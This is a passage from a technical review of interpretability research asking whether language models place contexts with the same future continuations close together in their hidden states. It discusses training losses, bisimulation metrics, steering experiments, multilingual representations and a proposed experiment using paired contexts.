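The more relevant comparison is between routes that share both a node and a goal. Zhong and colleagues made it for next-token training, multi-token training and their own method, latent semantic enhancement. Their method adds two terms to the multi-token loss:

0.1 Σₖ ‖ĥₖ − hₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖² + 0.1 Σₖ ‖ĥₖ − E(xₙ₊ₖ)‖²

Here ĥₖ is the vector from which the network at position n predicts the token k places ahead. The first term pulls ĥₖ toward the hidden state that the network reaches after reading the true tokens between position n and that token. The second pulls it toward E(xₙ₊ₖ), the token's input vector. Both terms are meant to tie long-range predictions to the actual route, so that the network doesn't learn shortcuts like A → D.

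The gap in the table is the similarity of routes at the same node minus that of routes at different nodes.

| Graph and training | Same goal, same node | Same goal, different nodes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, next token | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Random, four tokens | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Random, four tokens with anchoring | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Streets, next token | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
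| Streets, four tokens | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Streets, four tokens with anchoring | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Next-token training alone places same-state routes closer together than other routes, as the conjecture predicts, although a cosine of 0.2 or 0.3 is far from full merging. Objectives that look further ahead widen the gap on the street graph but narrow it on the random graph, because there the similarity between different nodes rises even more than the similarity within a node. The increase for control routes with the same goal is not minor on the random graph, although Zhong and colleagues describe the increases in the controls that way.

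Even these pairs may not have exactly equal futures. According to the main text, routes are matched by the node they reach next, but according to a caption in the appendix, they are matched by their current node. If they are matched by the next node, the two routes may still be at different nodes and need different next tokens. The training routes also include detours and recoveries from wrong turns, so a route's history may help predict how it continues.

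An experiment in the appendix shows why the control pairs matter. When Zhong and colleagues left out the term with the input vectors and gave the other term more weight, the similarity of same-state routes on a street graph rose from 0.248 with next-token training to 0.814. But the similarity of pairs with different goals and different nodes also rose, from 0.051 to 0.681. Nearly all the hidden states moved closer together, and the gap between same-state and unrelated pairs shrank from 0.197 to 0.133. The network still completed 97.3% of its routes, slightly more than the next-token network's 96.2%.

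The results for taxi routes lack such a control:

| Training | Same-state similarity | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Location probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.926 |
| Four tokens | 0.722 | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.964 |
| Eight tokens | 0.820 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.964 |
| Four tokens with anchoring | 0.791 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.943 |
| Eight tokens with anchoring | 0.851 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.967 |

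The increase from 0.693 to 0.851 could reflect merging of same-state routes, a general rise in similarity like the one on the street graph, or both. The probe's higher accuracy is evidence only of separation, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Measuring routes with the same goal at different intersections would help to do so.

### What the longer objectives cost

All the longer objectives lowered distinction precision on the taxi routes. Anchoring reversed part of this drop for four-token training but not for eight-token training. This is consistent with the shortcut problem in the linear model, since a network that groups contexts by a shared later token can lose differences that affect the tokens in between.

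In the graph experiments, Zhong and colleagues measured this problem directly, using cases where a legal move and an illegal one could both precede the same later token. When they trained models to predict four tokens instead of one, the average probability of the illegal move rose from 0.000022 to 0.000133 on the street graph, and the total probability of all legal moves fell from 0.998 to 0.989. If those totals held at every step, a route of 20 randomly sampled moves would contain an illegal one about 20% of the time instead of 4%. Anchoring made the drop smaller, leaving the total probability of legal moves at 0.994.

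Predicting further ahead didn't always make the networks better at finding routes either. When they were trained on only half of the possible start and goal pairs, their success rate on new pairs in a random graph was 91.8% with next-token training and 87.7% with four-token training.

### Losses that demand merging

None of the losses so far compares the hidden states of two different contexts, as reinforcement-learning losses based on a bisimulation metric do. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* gives the metric as

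d(s₁, s₂) = |R(s₁) − R(s₂)| + γ W_d(P₁, P₂)

R is the reward, γ is a discount factor, and P₁ and P₂ are the distributions over the states that follow. The Wasserstein distance W_d is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states costs their distance d. A loss that enforces this metric on representations z₁ and z₂ penalises the mismatch:

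(‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W(P̂₁, P̂₂))²

P̂₁ and P̂₂ are the network's own predictions of what follows. If two states have the same reward and the same predicted future, the loss is zero only when their representations are identical, so this objective trains the network to do what the merging claim describes.

Methods that only predict rewards and future representations offer less, even when their theory refers to bisimulation. The method of Gelada and colleagues trains a representation φ to predict the reward and the next representation. They prove that if both losses are zero,

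|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K · ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖

Q is the expected total discounted reward after action a, and K limits how quickly predicted values can change with the representation. If K is 10 and two states differ in value by 5, their representations must be at least 0.5 apart. The theorem guarantees this separation, but it allows states with equal values to be any distance apart.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) proves that a perfectly trained encoder groups histories into a bisimulation. The encoder could still separate histories with the same future, because giving every history its own group is also a bisimulation. According to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), the largest bisimulation keeps exactly the information needed to predict rewards and make decisions, but computing it exactly is infeasible in complex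 environments.

A language model has no rewards, so the closest reinforcement-learning precedent may be *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which drops the reward term and compares only how states evolve. The remaining equation, d = γW_d, has a trivial solution in which the distance between all states is zero. Such a method therefore needs something else to keep states apart, and in a language model the next-token loss could do this.

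A loss designed to merge states with the same future rewards can still fail to merge them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested a bisimulation loss in environments with irrelevant noise that changed gradually over time. Because the current noise helped predict later noise, both the learned model of what comes next and the representation tracked it. States that differed only in this noise stayed apart, although it had no effect on the rewards.

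## Evidence from models of natural text

Researchers can look up which contexts have the same future in taxi routes and board games, but not in natural text, where two contexts rarely have exactly the same future. Contexts with similar futures also tend to share words and a topic. Two reports of the same football match will probably continue in similar ways, but a model might store them close together just because both name the same players.

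### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to text so that part of the correct answer would be known. Gemma-2-2B, a language model, wrote about 100 million tokens of ordinary-looking text while the variable slightly changed its choice of words. The variable had eight states, each tied to one direction in Gemma's hidden state. At every token, Jerpelea pushed Gemma's hidden state along the direction for the variable's current state. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions from the thousands in a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few of its directions.

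The eight states formed a ring. After each token, the variable stayed in its state with probability 0.95 or moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so it spent about 20 tokens in a state at a time. Jerpelea had the writer's token probabilities for every state and could therefore calculate an ideal observer's beliefs with the same update rule as for Mess3. The chance of moving from state i to state j and then writing a given token is the probability of the move times the writer's probability for the token under the push for state j. A single token provides weak evidence, about 0.05 to 0.1 nats. If a word has a probability of 1.1% in one state and 1.0% in another, reading it shifts even odds between the two only to 52 to 48.

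Jerpelea then trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on the text alone and fitted linear maps from its hidden states to the ideal beliefs. On new documents, the map from the best layer had an R² of 0.49. Its top-ranked state was the true one for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

Two control networks help to explain this result. One was trained on text that the same writer produced without any pushes. Its hidden states fitted the beliefs poorly, but they identified the state more often than chance because the eight directions are features of ordinary text. The other was trained on text with the same eight directions and the same average stay in each state, but the variable could jump from any state to any other. On the ring documents, this network reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising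 the state in the recent words, which a network can do without learning the ring structure.

The remaining 0.08 probably comes from information about which states can follow which. The two networks scored the same on the opening part of each document, before the variable first changes, where that information doesn't help.

The ring matters for the conjecture because neighbouring states have more similar futures than opposite ones. Jerpelea averaged the hidden states for each of the eight states, using only tokens before the first move so that traces of an earlier state couldn't make neighbours' averages more similar. At layer 11, a circle with the states in ring order accounted for 38% of the variance between the eight averages. The mean over all orders is 2/7, or 29%, so the circle is faint, but none of the other 2,519 orders fitted better. In both control networks, the ring order was unremarkable.

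This is evidence for a graded version of the conjecture, in which contexts with more similar futures have closer vectors. But it may not be independent of the belief result. An observer can never rule out a recent move to a neighbour, so the beliefs for neighbouring states overlap, and a network that encodes those beliefs would produce a ring anyway. Eight averages also can't show how widely the contexts within one state are scattered, and whether those contexts merge depends on that scatter.

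### Searching a large model for belief states

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in the language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing in advance what they would be about. A belief over three possibilities is a point in a triangle, as in the Mess3 experiment, and a belief over four is a point in a triangular pyramid. Both shapes are simplexes. Levinson took the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20, grouped those that lie in the same small subspace, and fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the hidden state. Thirteen groups qualified for closer tests, 11 of them fitted with triangles.

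A triangle can appear even if it doesn't encode a belief. Suppose one direction is active in questions, another in commands and a third in statements. Their points could fill out a triangle even though each direction covers only its own part of the text. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If the triangle does encode a belief, a position such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) should predict the next token better than any single direction can.

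Levinson tested this on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, predicting the model's log probability for each token first from the position in the simplex and then from each direction alone. The position gave better predictions than the best single direction in five of the 13 groups, for points near the corners, points in the interior, or both. Levinson also grouped directions at random for comparison. Three of these groups passed the same screening, but none passed the prediction test.

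The test has two weaknesses. A position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, while each direction it is compared with gives only one, so the position has an advantage even if it isn't a belief. Also, the random groups contained 17 to 51 directions, compared with 4 to 26 in the real groups, so their positions usually had to outperform the best of a larger number of directions. Comparing the position with two or three directions used together would be fairer.

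In one group, the corners seem to stand for grammatical person ("I", "you" and "they"). When Levinson pushed the hidden state toward a corner, the text that followed matched the corner's description 42% of the time. This was the highest score of any group, but random groups scored up to 36%. In the interior of the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most, this group's position also predicted worse than a single direction did.

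In all 13 groups, passages near the same corner had more similar next-token predictions than passages near different corners, as next-token merging would suggest. The same was true of the random groups, so this is weak evidence of such merging. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary, and they concern only the next token.

### Steering along a curve

Neither study settles whether the arrangement of hidden states affects what a model predicts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this by moving hidden states. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 hidden states of all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a loop in calendar order. The model's predictions also form a loop, because most of the probability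 not assigned to the right day goes to the days next to it.

The researchers then moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the averages. Following the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the prediction through Tuesday and Wednesday, while straight lines made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent. The table gives the correlation between distances in hidden states and distances in predictions, and how far the predictions strayed from natural ones during steering.

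| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also started from the desired predictions and searched for hidden states that would make the model's output change smoothly from one answer to the next. In all four tasks, the path through these states was closer to the curve than a straight line was.

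The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any curve that visits the letters in alphabetical order has A and Z far apart along its length, wherever the points lie. The interventions are more convincing because they show that a short move along the curve changes the next-token prediction a little and a longer move changes it more, as the next-token version of the conjecture would suggest. Straight-line distance, the usual measure in tests of the conjecture, matched the predictions much less well than distance along the curve. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along a curve that bends back on itself.

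"Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" have the same answer, Wednesday, and therefore nearly the same future. The spread of such questions' hidden states around their average would directly measure merging, but Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each answer before comparing distances.

### Sentences with the same meaning

Translations share a meaning but few words, so wording can't easily explain why a model would represent them similarly. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last token and subtracted the average for sentences that don't match. Translations were closer than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers. Similarly, "5+3" was closer to "two plus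 six" than to expressions with a different value, although the two share no numbers.

Other studies also found that languages share the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a sentence and its translation have the most similar sets of nearest neighbours in the middle layers. English doesn't have to dominate the training data for this to happen. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a GPT-2 trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, whose middle layers were also the most multilingual.

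Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models on data containing 0 to 5% translated sentence pairs. The two languages shared representations in the middle layers to about the same degree in all four models, so models don't need translated pairs to develop shared representations.

However, they also found that random English–Finnish pairs had high cosines in the middle layers, and that translations were closer than random pairs even in an untrained network, perhaps because names look alike in both languages. A form of canonical correlation analysis gave clearer results, with scores of about 0.7 after training, far above those of the untrained network. But that method allows a linear map between the two languages, so a high score doesn't mean that translations are close.

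Where a model places English concepts can also depend on which other language it learns. *Double Trouble* (2026) found this in models that learned English together with one of eight other languages. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, which also seem to be the layers most shared between languages.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* compared about 2,000 short English sentences with their paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". At the best layer, the right paraphrase was among the three with the highest cosine similarity for 85% of the sentences. This is good evidence that paraphrases are close together, although many of them share words. Grammar also strongly affects which sentences are close. Sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings had similar neighbourhoods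 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Removing the component that such sentences share raised the success rate for paraphrases from 85% to 90%.

### Having the same neighbours without being close

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why a network might represent translations most similarly in its middle layers. In their artificial languages, each sentence starts as an abstract root, which several levels of rules expand into words. Two languages share the upper rules but have their own lower ones. An ideal predictor works up from the words it has read to the abstract levels, then back down to the next word. Transformers trained on these languages followed roughly the same pattern, and their representations of translations were most similar in the middle layers.

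The theory also distinguishes between having similar neighbours and being close to each other. Suppose three English sentences have the hidden states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), and their French translations have (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 5), in the same order. The distances between the English sentences match those between their translations. But the French sentence closest to the English sentence at (5, 0) is the one at (0, 1), and the English sentence's actual translation, at (0, 5), is the farthest away.

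Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. If the training data never mixed the two languages in one sentence, translations had similar neighbours, but a linear probe trained to detect a shared feature in one language failed in the other. With enough mixed sentences, the probe worked in both.

Studies that compare neighbours, such as *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, can't show that translations lie close together, because even models trained separately can score well on similar measures. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used centred kernel alignment to compare models that each learned a single language, and found a similarity of 0.81 for English and French and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. The distance between these vectors has no meaning because they belong to different models. Wu and colleagues' cosines don't have this problem, because they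 compare vectors directly within one model.

### Why a shared meaning is not a shared future

A sentence and its translation have very different futures. English usually follows "The cat sat on the", and French usually follows "Le chat s'est assis sur le", so the total variation distance between their continuations is close to 1 after a few tokens. If a middle layer places the two together, it groups them by something more abstract than a distribution over tokens, and later layers must separate them again to predict the next word. Closeness between translations is therefore an example of contexts with different futures lying relatively close, not evidence of full-future merging.

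Paraphrases in the same language are better candidates, but their futures can also differ, because a formal sentence tends to be followed by more formal text than its casual paraphrase is.

Contexts can also have the same future without sharing a meaning. Suppose a chemistry question and a history question both have the answer B, and each document ends after the answer. If the model is certain of both answers, the two contexts have the same full future. Pairs like this would be useful because a shared topic couldn't explain any closeness between their hidden states.

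*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) comes a little closer to comparing futures, because it uses only pairs of inputs for which the model's predictions were both correct. The pairs differed in language or word order, and their cosine similarities all rose to fairly high values in the final layers. The rise alone is weak evidence, because unrelated contexts often have high cosine similarities there too.

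### Measuring the future by sampling

The sampling method in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* measures the difference between two futures directly, using 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each of two prompts, u and v:

d(u, v) = average over the samples w of |(1/m) log [P(w | u) / P(w | v)]|

Here m is the number of tokens in w. A ten-token continuation with a log probability of −20 after u and −26 after v contributes 0.6.

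The study compared these distances with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. For Falcon-7B, the average rank correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.22 for a method that used only the next-token distribution. The next token often gives little information about the context, because a word like "The" is likely to start the next sentence whatever came before. Two contexts can therefore have similar next-token distributions even when their later continuations differ a lot.

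The study didn't compare its distances with distances between hidden states, but it shows that a direct test is practical, since 10 to 20 samples per prompt gave most of the benefit of using more.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) come close to a direct test in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, but they use the next token rather than longer continuations. They compared the hidden states of one word, such as "bank" or "mouse", in two contexts that give it different meanings. At each layer, they also applied the unembedding to both states to see how much the resulting predictions differed.

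In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between the two states rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. The difference between the predictions kept growing through the late layers. GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern. As with the output directions that Xu studied, two states can look similar by cosine even though the model predicts different words from them.

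Scott and colleagues also copied hidden states from one context into the other. When they did this in the early layers of Qwen2.5-32B, the ten most likely next tokens overlapped by about 23% with those of the source context, compared with about 95% in the late layers. The high overlap in the late layers is expected, because few layers remain that could change the prediction. The researchers chose pairs with clearly different predictions, so the study tests whether the model separates contexts with different futures and can't show whether it places contexts with the same future close together.

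### A direct test

Three contexts show how a test could tell the competing explanations apart:

- u: "Anna handed the keys to Ben, so the person with the"
- v: "Ben got the keys from Anna, so the person with the"
- x: "Ben handed the keys to Anna, so the person with the"

The next token is very likely to be "keys" in all three contexts. Soon after it, "Ben" should follow in u and v, and "Anna" in x. But u has exactly the same words as x, so a model that groups contexts by wording would put u with x instead of with v.

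| If a layer groups contexts by | u and v are | u and x are |
|---|---|---|
| The whole future | close | far apart |
| Only the next token | close | close |
| Wording | farther apart | close |

A full experiment would need thousands of pairs, including some from real documents, and could run as follows:

1. Choose pairs of contexts that have similar lengths and end with the same token.
2. Sample perhaps 100 continuations of 50 tokens from each context.
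3. Estimate how much the two futures differ, separating the next token from later ones.
4. Match pairs on word overlap, topic and next-token difference, so that they differ mainly in their later futures.
5. At every layer, subtract the mean vector, measure the distance between the two hidden states, and divide it by the average for random pairs.
6. Repeat this at several points in training, starting with the untrained network.
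7. Swap hidden states between the contexts and sample new continuations.

For the third step, the chain rule splits the KL divergence into one term per token:

KLₖ(u ‖ v) = Σᵢ E[KL(p(· | u w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | v w₁…wᵢ₋₁))]

The expectation E is over continuations w sampled after u, and i runs from 1 to k. The first term is the next-token difference, and the remaining terms sum to the difference in the later future. Each term uses the model's full distribution at that step, so the estimate is less noisy than one based only on the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Averaging this estimate with the one from continuations sampled after v makes it symmetric.

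If a layer groups contexts by their full futures, then among pairs with equal next-token differences, contexts that differ more in later tokens should be farther apart. The later difference should have no effect if the layer groups contexts only by the next token.

The matching in the fourth step needs a good measure of topic. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) provide a precedent in *From Associations to Activations*. They had eight models judge which words are related, then tested whether these judgments predicted the similarity of the models' own hidden states. The judgments improved predictions beyond what simple word vectors and the hidden states of other models could achieve. They studied only single nouns, but the same comparisons would work for contexts.

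A model's own continuations aren't enough for this test. A model that can't tell two contexts apart will give them similar hidden states and similar continuations, so the two measures will agree even if the true futures differ. A stronger model could estimate the futures instead. Jerpelea's planted text offers an even better check because its source is known. The true probability of each next token is the average of the writer's probabilities in the eight states, weighted by the ideal observer's belief about the variable's next state. Researchers could therefore calculate how much two futures differ and compare that with distances in the transformer trained on that text.

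Comparing checkpoints would show how much of the closeness comes from training. Leino and Tiedemann's untrained network shows why the comparison needs to include the model before training. Checkpoints may also show when the closeness develops. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* reports that in Pythia-6.9B, the component shared by sentences with the same grammar was already large very early in training, while the component shared by translations grew later. An effect of text further ahead might likewise appear only after the model has learned simpler patterns.

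Swapping hidden states would test whether the distances matter for prediction. Replacing the last vector of u with that of v should leave the continuations nearly unchanged, while using the vector of x should make "Anna" more likely. A random change of the same length as the swap makes provides a baseline. If the vectors of u and v are far apart but swapping them has less effect than the random change, the difference between them hardly affects the model's predictions.

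A swap at one position can also fail because a model's effective state is spread over the whole context, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) argues, and later tokens can still attend to the original names. The experiment should therefore replace the vectors at more and more positions, starting from the end. Replacing every vector at every layer would turn u into x, so the experiment should measure how few replacements are enough to change "Ben" to "Anna".
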